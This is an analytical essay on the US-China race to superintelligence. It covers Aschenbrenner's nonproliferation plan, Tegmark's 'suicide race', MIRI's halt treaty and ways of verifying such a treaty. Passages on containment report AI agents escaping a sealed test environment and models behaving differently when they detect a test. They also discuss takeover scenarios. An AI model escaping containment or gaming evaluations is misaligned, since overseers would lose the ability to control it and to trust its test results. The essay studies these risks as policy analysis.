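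Trump has taken up the language of the race. Rendall and colleagues quote him in September 2026 proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But private companies still build America's leading systems in competition with one another, so the country lacks the single decision-maker who was supposed to slow down when necessary. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a national project hasn't failed yet, because he expected it to start between late 2026 and 2028.

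### Winning in order to stop everyone else

Building an aligned superintelligence wouldn't make the world safe if another country could build a misaligned one a year later. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the winner to enforce nonproliferation by preventing other states or groups from building superintelligence.

The United States would first build a system that it could control, then use it to design weapons and defences until no rival could threaten the country. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits, as in the entente, and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technologies with military uses. The United States would make its offer to China once it was clear that America was going to win, and would also promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

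Somebody would have to check that countries were keeping to the bargain. The obvious method is to track the world's compute, because a country that has given up superintelligence shouldn't need a vast cluster of advanced chips closed to inspectors. If inspectors found a forbidden project, America would have to shut it down by pressure, hacking or force. Aschenbrenner also wants tools for disabling rogue superintelligences that escape from other people's careless projects.

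He takes the idea from nuclear weapons, where America offered help with peaceful atomic energy in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by its military power. He considers this the only path that has been shown to work. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still rejected the 1946 American plan for international control and built a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting them. The treaty is good evidence that two rivals can restrain third countries together, but not that a winner can make its main rival give up.

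### Singletons and pivotal acts

Aschenbrenner's regime is a recent version of an older idea that Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government, a dictator or an AI could be a singleton. Bostrom thought the first project to build a superintelligence might be able to form one, but he did not assume that this would be good. A singleton could end arms races, but a bad one might never lose power.

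Eliezer Yudkowsky's "pivotal act" is much more limited. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that the first people with an aligned AGI would have to use it for one large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. He uses the example to show how much power the task would require, and doesn't propose doing it. The act would only need to gain time, and nobody would have to govern the world afterwards, whereas Aschenbrenner's regime would have to keep inspecting and enforcing for as long as people could build superintelligence.

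Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they consider a scenario in which the American government races to superintelligence and takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. For the project to succeed, America would have to keep its lead, turn that lead into a decisive advantage, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, retain control of its AI, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home. They think some of these tasks are so hard that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous, and they prefer an international halt.

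The project has to succeed at all six tasks on their list, so it could fail even if each task looks likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an 80% chance of success and that the chances were independent. America would then have only about a 26% chance of succeeding at all six. The true figure could be higher, because the chances aren't really independent and a large lead would make several of the tasks easier.

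### Aligning one system, once

The best argument for this plan is that people would have to solve alignment only once. If ten projects reach superintelligence separately, each has to align its own system, and one careless group could cause a catastrophe for everyone. If the first project stops the other nine, only the first has to succeed. People who think alignment is possible but expect most developers to fail at it therefore have a good reason to want one competent developer in charge.

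However, the one system that people do align has to be strong enough to police the world. It might have to find hidden data centres, break into military networks and protect America from nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner is fairly optimistic about aligning somewhat superhuman systems, but a system that can do all this may be one of the vastly superhuman ones that scare him. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that no task a safely weak AI could carry out would be enough to stop everyone else.

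Aschenbrenner could reply that America doesn't need anything so strong, since he thinks it could gain a decisive military advantage without godlike inventions. Millions of somewhat superhuman systems and control of the chip supply might be enough. The project could then stop while people can still check the systems' work, and enforce nonproliferation from there. This would work only if AI can defeat a nuclear power before it becomes too smart for people to supervise. The Gulf War doesn't help settle whether it can, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

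The plan also could not be tested in advance. If some faults appear only once AI is more powerful than people, as Amodei fears, this system would already control the world's most powerful armed forces by the time anyone saw those faults. If the alignment had failed, the plan would have given the AI the dominance meant to protect people from AI. Rendall and colleagues write that the AI might then itself be at the top of the new hierarchy.

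Some people would race even if they thought failure was likely. One comment on *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* argues that even if the risk of doom is 95%, who wins in the other 5% matters a great deal, because the winner will probably dominate the world. If doom happens, who built the system makes no difference. This position is consistent, but it assumes that the 95% is fixed. Another comment says that there are options besides building doomsday weapons and watching others build them. If an agreement with China lowered the risk even to 80%, survival would be four times as likely, and that would probably matter more than who won.

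### What other countries would have to accept

Aschenbrenner expects that if the project builds an aligned system, China will take the deal because it will have no better option by then. But a promise of noninterference would be hard to believe from a country that could disable China's nuclear weapons. Only its own restraint would make America keep the promise, and the next president might not want to.

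China would get a more reliable deal by bargaining earlier, while it could still refuse. But Aschenbrenner thinks early agreements on superintelligence would be too unstable, because either side could secretly start a crash programme and win. On his view, an agreement is possible only once China can no longer make America keep its side of the deal.

China also has a reason to sabotage the project or attack data centres before America is ready. Katzke and Futerman argue that America can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would do, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. Nobody could hide a trillion-dollar project, and its supporters have already told the world that it would be decisive. If China still thought it could win, the race would be close, and America would have no time for safety. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives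 for a first strike to be tremendous. He hopes that his offer would dissuade China from a last attempt to stop the project, but that would require China to trust the offer more than it feared the outcome.

Countries that aren't America's rivals would object too. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote in its elections, yet an American president would decide what technology their countries could develop. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked, and a way to pass its benefits to ordinary Americans. These controls might reduce the risk of a power grab in the United States, but they would do very little for people in countries such as Brazil or India.

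In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that close allies could act as a check. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. But in 1946, a year after the war, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, America's closest ally, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. Today's allies therefore have reason to ask for more than a promise.

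### A project with several owners

Some writers would therefore give other countries a formal share in the project. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, use Intelsat as their model. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested. America began with about 61% of the votes, and its share fell as the organisation grew. The other members got a say in the network and a share of its returns, which they wouldn't have had if America had built it alone.

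An AGI project on these lines could offer allies votes and revenue in exchange for money, researchers and chipmaking equipment. Those allies would have less reason to build rival systems, and America would find it harder to use the technology against their wishes. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own satellite network. That was tolerable because the network didn't endanger anyone, but a second superintelligence might. An alliance of democracies would make the monopoly more legitimate to its members, but China would have almost as much to fear from the alliance as from America alone.

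In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a broader body, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. If China joined, it would become a partner instead of the main rival. But the United States and China would both have to open their data centres to inspection to show that they had no secret project, just as they would under a halt. The consortium would also give more people access to its secrets and would probably make decisions more slowly than one government.

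Like a national project, the consortium would have to align its system before using it. But with no rival a few months behind, it could wait until it had good evidence that the alignment worked, even if that took twenty years.

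## The case that a race is lost whoever wins it

An international consortium could wait twenty years for good evidence of alignment because it would have no rivals, but two countries in a race can't wait that long. The coordination side expects the country that finishes first to have a superintelligence it can't control, and thinks both countries would then have lost.

### Tegmark's suicide race

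Max Tegmark made this argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the essay subtitled *The AGI Entente Delusion*. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, a finish by either side ruins both. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race, and his reasons amount to this:

1. Companies will probably build AGI before anyone works out how to align or control it.
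2. AGI will soon become far more capable than people.
3. If nobody knows how to align or control such a system, people will lose control of it, whichever country built it.
4. So the country that wins the race will probably lose control of what it has built, and everyone else will lose with it.

Tegmark adds that an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both countries would then cut corners on safety. For the second step he quotes Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and said we should expect them to take control. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that this could happen, as Tegmark points out, but they predict that they won't lose control. So they mostly disagree with him about the first step.

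That step depends only on whether AGI arrives before alignment is solved. With alignment thirty years away, the argument holds if AGI takes five years but fails if it takes forty. Tegmark thinks AGI will come first because engineers can build things without understanding their natural counterparts. People built aeroplanes long before they could build a mechanical bird, and they are building thinking machines without understanding the brain. He also thinks most alignment work has trained chatbots not to say bad things. A chatbot trained this way could still want bad things, just as a committed Nazi could learn never to reveal his views and still hold them.

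Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. A commenter proposed training the system on large artificial datasets that show human values, before it is able to manipulate its evaluators. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. Jet engines must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour of use, and he thought it would be crazy to launch AGI without a comparable figure. The commenter answered that proofs were unnecessary and that several imperfect safeguards could be enough together.

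Tegmark's standard is a good reason not to launch AGI, but it doesn't establish his first step. The race is suicidal only if failure is likely, and the lack of a proof shows just that nobody knows how likely failure is. Another commenter, who agreed with most of the essay, thought decent alignment plans existed and concluded that it was "not clearly a suicide race".

### Competing in tools

Tegmark wants America to keep competing in AI by developing "tool AI" as fast as it can. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. One example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

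Governments would regulate AI much as they regulate medicines. A company would have to show that its system was controllable before selling it. The rules would also cover the development of AGI that might be uncontrollable, just as existing rules cover bioengineering that could cause a pandemic. Tegmark thinks AGI that met this standard would be worth waiting another couple of decades for, and that the prospect of huge profits would encourage companies to work on alignment in the meantime.

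Tegmark's proposal begins with each country setting its own safety standards, rather than with a treaty. He notes that America and China each adopted standards for medicines and aircraft for their own benefit, and only later compared them. He expects the same with AI, because neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a company to build something that removes it from power. Once both countries had rules at home, they would share a reason to press other countries to adopt them.

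Several commenters objected to the definition. If a tool is any AI that people can control, then "build tools" means little more than "build AI safely", which everyone already wanted to do. AlphaFold is easy to classify because it does one job, but one commenter asked how to classify OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier and could reason through problems in many fields. Another warned that even a benign assistant might produce catastrophic code in response to a single question. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and permit more limited ones.

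The line has become harder to draw since 2024. AI systems now write most of the code at major AI companies, so a strict regulator would hold back some systems the industry depends on. If America restricted them and China didn't, America could fall behind in the tools Tegmark wants it to compete in.

Another commenter pointed out that either government could enforce strict rules on products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. National self-interest would deter a government from doing this only if it already believed that AGI would be uncontrollable. The tool strategy therefore depends on leaders accepting the first step of Tegmark's argument.

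### Why the builder's nationality wouldn't matter

Tegmark thinks alignment is highly unlikely to be solved in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

Soares explained the reasoning to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast interview. Developers understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside a model, but not the numbers that result. Soares compares this to breeding animals without understanding their DNA. He expects this process to produce systems with drives that nobody intended. An AI could satisfy nearly any drive better with more resources, so it would compete with people for land, energy and materials.

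People would then have to fight something that thinks much faster than they do and can copy itself. Soares says that predicting how to fight it would be like someone in 1800 predicting how to fight a modern army. Bateman objected that an AI, unlike early humans, would have someone cleverer watching it who could switch it off. Soares agreed that this gives people more of a chance. But he thinks they can only practise on systems too weak to escape, and will eventually have to rely on their methods, with only one attempt, on a system that could take over if the methods failed.

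This reasoning applies whoever owns the data centre, because an American company and a Chinese company would use similar methods and get AIs with similarly unintended drives.

But the book's claim applies only to AI built with something like "current techniques", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that alignment is impossible. If researchers invented and understood a very different way to build AI, it could matter a great deal which country built it first. A lead would help if it gave researchers enough time to do this, but a few months of safety work on existing models probably wouldn't be enough.

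The claim that the builder's nationality makes no difference makes sense only to someone who is nearly certain that every builder would fail. If an American project had a 10% chance of aligning its system and a Chinese project had a 5% chance, someone who was sure that one of them would go ahead would have a reason to prefer the American one.

Preferring a halt to a race takes much less confidence. The treaty proposal discusses what governments should do even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, as some other experts estimate. Most people would probably wait if a reliable halt were available. The choice is less obvious for a government that doesn't trust the halt. In Katzke and Futerman's example, Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which Washington considers just as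 bad, whether China loses control or dominates America. Washington will then build superintelligence itself, because 10% is the smaller risk.

With those numbers, Washington would prefer a halt once it put the risk of losing control above 20%. That threshold rises with its suspicion of China. If it were 60% sure that China would go ahead, it would accept any risk up to 60%. The more confident people are that alignment will fail, the less they need to trust China to prefer a halt.

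### Dangers that remain if alignment might work

A race can also be a mistake even if it isn't suicidal. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a May 2025 post, observes that an arms race can leave both countries worse off than before, even if one gains power over the other. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what America would do after beating China by a year or two, given that China would catch up if America did nothing.

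Katzke and Futerman accept the two beliefs that lead people to race and work out what else follows from them, without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. The first belief is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do.

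If both beliefs are true, China and Russia have as much to fear from an American project as America has to fear from a Chinese one. They might attack American data centres before America finished, using conventional weapons or cyberattacks in the hope that America wouldn't start a nuclear war over it. Katzke and Futerman don't think better security would solve the problem. It could stop China from erasing America's lead by stealing the model, but it would also make an attack more attractive. If the project were concentrated in a few guarded places, an attacker would also need to hit fewer targets.

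If AI can give a country a decisive advantage, as those who favor racing believe, loss of control is also both worse and more likely. It is worse because an AI that can defeat any army can defeat its owner's. It is more likely because the AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of other countries' soldiers and AI systems, and methods that controlled last month's version might not control this month's.

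The third danger is to liberal democracy, which the race is supposed to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of America as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. A race would also encourage the government to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have little say in who held this power or how they could use it.

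Solving alignment wouldn't remove this last danger and could make it worse, since an AI that reliably obeys its operators would also obey them during a coup. Nor would it remove the danger of war, because China would have to attack before anyone knew whether alignment had worked. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore the part of the coordination side's case that depends least on alignment. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, a situation known as a trust dilemma.

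Their argument works best against Aschenbrenner, who says outright that superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker against someone who wants a lead only so that American companies have time to be careful, and who might expect AI to improve gradually and never disarm a nuclear power. Amodei wants a lead partly for this reason, but he also wants the coalition to achieve military superiority, so the objection applies to at least half of his case.

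### The triple risk

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues grouped the dangers of a race under three headings: being overtaken, war, and loss of control. The first makes more sense as a reason not to race given their doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, because America would be provoking China into a contest that America might then lose. If China is already racing as fast as it can, the risk of being overtaken is no reason to hold back, since a country that doesn't race can be overtaken too.

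Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that anyone would attack to stop a superintelligence project, because superintelligence is still theoretical and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or America going to war with a nuclear power over data centres that seem harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one country could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

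War could also start through miscalculation. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might already have lost control of its networks to a cyberattack without knowing it. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Rendall and colleagues worry about Taiwan in particular, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between America and China.

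The two papers' different views of governments also affect how likely an agreement is. Leaders who ignore superintelligence won't start a war or sign a treaty to prevent it. If they understood it, they might sign a treaty, but they might also decide that a rival's project was worth attacking.

Rendall and colleagues think losing control of AI is so large a danger that it would be foolish to ignore even if it probably won't happen. They report that 40% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That isn't a forecast of extinction, because people might notice such a system and stop it. A race increases the danger because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everybody. It may also lead officials who fear losing to China to accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people said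 "better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

The three authors think governments should share solutions to alignment even without a treaty, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, America similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably might also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a missile more accurate.

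### What if China refused?

One commenter asked Tegmark whether he would support the entente if there were compelling evidence that China wouldn't cooperate. Supporters of racing commonly claim something similar, that China would race whatever America did.

Tegmark said that America and China didn't need an agreement to abstain from building AGI, because each would do so in its own interest once its leaders understood that AGI was uncontrollable. He said they didn't understand this yet because of a disinformation campaign. He did not say what America should do if China's leaders heard the argument, disbelieved it and kept going.

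Tegmark's reply to someone else suggests that he would still oppose the entente. That commenter suspected that Amodei considered permanent authoritarianism much more likely than extinction, unless somebody acted to prevent it. Tegmark answered that even for someone with that view, it would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it, presumably because an uncontrollable AGI wouldn't protect anyone from authoritarianism. He thought America and China would do better to build powerful tools they could control and rely on nuclear deterrence to keep the peace.

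This is a good reason for America not to build an uncontrollable AGI, but it doesn't protect America from one built in China. A third commenter drew the opposite conclusion to Tegmark's, arguing that if China is almost certain to race, America might do best to race too, even if an AI takeover is very likely. For that to be right, America would need to have a better chance than China of keeping control, or to care strongly about who rules if control succeeds. Like the argument for racing at a 95% risk of doom, this one assumes that racing wouldn't change the risk.

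Yudkowsky and Soares would try to stop a country that refused a ban. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, they say that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it against reckless countries. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat is credible against a small country, but carrying it out against China would risk nuclear war, so the coordination side has no safe answer if China is determined to go ahead.

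### What if the winner kept it in the lab?

Another commenter on *The Hopium Wars* pointed out that people might race without believing they could safely release what they built. They might want a dangerous AGI in a sealed laboratory to measure how dangerous it was, test ways of controlling it, and learn what to fear from a rival's version. Such people wouldn't regard the race as suicidal. Warning them about AGI could make them race harder, unless the warning convinced them that the AGI would escape from the lab.

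This is a serious problem for Tegmark, because he relies on frightened governments choosing to stop. He doesn't appear to have answered it in the discussion, although his essay implies one answer. He compares AGI to research that could cause a pandemic. The rules for such research apply inside the laboratory, because an accident there could harm everyone outside.

Other commenters debated whether containment could work. One thought that slowing the system down to make it safer to study would be too great a sacrifice to be realistic. Another replied that people would accept the sacrifice once they saw clear evidence of danger, and that laboratories could then start with very tight restrictions, such as running the system slowly and adding noise to its computations, and relax them as tests went well. But this commenter also feared that laboratories might tighten their control only after an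 incident, and that the first incident could be too severe to recover from.

The OpenAI agents that broke out of a sealed test environment in July 2026 give each side some evidence. They escaped although they were far weaker than a superintelligence. But OpenAI discovered what had happened and could still pause its training, which is how the racing side expects people to learn. Soares's distinction between practice and the single real attempt makes this limited comfort, because people can learn from an escape only if they are still in charge afterwards. Rendall and colleagues also note that models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test, so a system might do well in the lab because it detects that it is in one.

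Containment would also make it harder for the winner to use its AI. An AI sealed in a lab can't defend a network or track submarines, so the winner would have to connect it to the outside world for such tasks, probably before its rival caught up. The winner could instead keep the AI contained and build only what it designed. But as Soares points out, people who received a cancer cure from something much smarter than themselves would struggle to tell what else the cure did. They would have the same difficulty with a weapon.

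## What an international halt would contain and how it would be checked

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an agreement that would do this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which the team thinks could take decades. The team accepts that America would give up its lead in AI, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

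In 2026 MIRI published a plain-language *Summary*, and the version in conference proceedings that July kept the same framework. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advised governments against starting with smaller steps. The November draft gives an example of a gradual route, in which America and China would first make joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and would later test ways of checking each other's chips.

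### What the two countries would sign

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could join later. A technical body under the Council would propose detailed rules, keep a register of chips and coordinate inspections. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The central rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Below 10²² operations, developers could train whatever they liked. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

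Many developers have already passed the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but could add only 10²³ operations of further training. The MIRI team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the team proposes a low limit on computation instead.

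Every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a registered building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models on them.

The draft also bans research into better AI chips, more efficient training and ways to spread training across many sites. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. To enforce the ban, the two governments could interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Such a ban has some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has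 treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone creates them. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this is constitutional.

### Following the chips

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a halt could suit both governments and still fail because neither could tell whether the other was cheating. The obvious place to start checking is at chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Taiwan's disputed status might prevent it from signing an agreement, but it already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China makes some AI chips of its own, so inspectors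 would need access to its factories too.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Sales records would account for most of them, but the MIRI team thinks smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. The MIRI team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. It is unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a data centre could escape detection if it were underwater or had very good security.

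At a registered site, inspectors would check serial numbers and count the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate this as highly feasible within a year. They think that within two years the two countries could jointly monitor everything entering and leaving the site. Inspectors could also check for hidden rooms by comparing the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

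If a country suspected that another had an unregistered site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and America could each veto inspections on their own soil. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites and could treat a veto as a sign of guilt, but it would then have to accuse a nuclear power of cheating without having inspected the site.

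### Checking what the chips are doing

A registered data centre could run a chatbot during the day and secretly train a forbidden model at night. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so inspectors could make the owner install slow network cables. They could also measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

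Companies and armies won't want foreign inspectors looking through their code. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to check a data centre's work without revealing it:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a kind of digital fingerprint of the data and code that the chips use.
2. The owner later takes the original data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
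3. The fingerprints prove that the owner has brought the right data.
4. A program checks whether the work followed the rules, and the other country sees only the result.

Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 governments could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Attaching monitoring equipment to the network might be quickest, since engineers could perhaps build and install it within months. Building new monitoring features into the AI chips would take several years, and it would be very hard to prove to China that an American chip had no secret functions.

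Part of this already works. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran code on private data from more than one organisation without revealing it. Such trials depend on security features like those in recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough to check commercial models, but wouldn't count on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

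The MIRI team believes that its agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. This differs from the five-year estimate because the two groups have different standards. Governments could check a halt crudely now if they were willing to station inspectors in data centres and switch off any chips they couldn't monitor. They would need the newer methods to keep using most of their chips and protect their secrets.

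### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

If a government hid 1,000 H100s in a warehouse and started training a model on the day the agreement took effect, the chips would use about 700 kilowatts, as much as roughly a thousand American homes. The MIRI team estimates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the upper limit, and when the authorities should have registered them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
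|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The project would reach the limit on day 12, two days after the authorities expected to have found it. This wouldn't be a disaster, because a model at the limit would use less computation than DeepSeek's did in 2024. The project would have to stay hidden for about four months to use ten times the limit, and for more than three years to use a hundred times the limit.

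The team thinks satellites would be only somewhat useful for finding a cluster of this size, and it doesn't count on electricity monitoring. Sales records, smuggling investigations, and whistleblowers would be more likely to expose the cluster. If the government had bought the chips openly, 1,000 of them would be missing from the register. If it had smuggled them in years earlier and employed only loyal staff, other countries could easily miss the project. The team expects foreign verifiers to find the cluster by day 10 as well, but that seems optimistic when the local police are helping to hide it.

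The government could also split the chips into 63 groups of 16, each too small to need registering. Using them together would be illegal, but inspectors would have no data centre to look for. For now, the poor connections between sites would slow the training, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. MIRI was still asking in April 2026 whether covert training of this kind could undermine an agreement.

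### Limits that get weaker every year

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate the MIRI team uses. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling the authorities. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the rate might be 60-fold a year for developers catching up with abilities others have already reached. At that rate, the same hundredfold fall would take less than fourteen months.

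The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency it could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Lower limits would mean monitoring smaller clusters, and eventually people's home computers. The team doubts that this would be possible and thinks it would be wrong even if it were.

The halt therefore depends on the ban on research. Other countries would probably notice a large secret programme, but the team accepts that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI, perhaps quickly. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design used in most modern language models, cut the computation required to about a seventh.

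A halt therefore has a time limit too, though probably a longer one than a lead of a few months or years provides. If the ban slowed progress so that the computation needed fell by a factor of 1.3 each year instead of three, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations would take more than seventeen years. That would be long enough if alignment took ten years to solve, but if it took fifty, the ban would have to stop nearly all progress throughout that time.

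The team also thought in August 2025 that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research. Once models can, inspectors will have to check what people use them for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The team doesn't know how difficult this would be. AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, so such checks may already be needed.

### Countries that refuse

Members wouldn't normally sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries started working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Any member with credible evidence could decide to do this on its own, and the others would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. A member could leave with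 a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

The MIRI team includes force in its proposal because one country could defeat the purpose of the halt. The team estimates that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only America and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. But if a single misaligned superintelligence can kill everyone, an AI agreement has to prevent every such failure.

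Countries have used force for this purpose before. In 2010 a computer virus reportedly developed by America and Israel destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive coalition and points out that former enemies have allied against urgent threats before. America and China might well cooperate to stop a third country.

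That doesn't explain how either would stop the other. Aschenbrenner wants one country to enforce the rules after it has won, whereas under this agreement two rivals would enforce them while each could still destroy the other. The MIRI team mentions three ways to make it harder for a country to leave, though the draft doesn't require any of them. America and China could each install switches in the other's data centres to permanently disable the chips. New chips could be made to lock unless several countries kept approving their use. Or countries could keep important data centres abroad, where others could seize or destroy them. These measures might discourage cheating too, but each country would have to give others, including its main rival, the power to cut off computers its economy relied on.

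### When the halt would end

The fifteen articles don't set out a test for ending the halt. The team suggests waiting until alignment researchers have been successfully solving the relevant problems for years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also wants strong protections against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the system. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

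Somebody would have to decide whether these conditions had been met. The Council acts unanimously, so either America or China could refuse to lift the limits even after researchers had solved alignment, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed. A country that expected to win might claim that alignment had been solved before it was.

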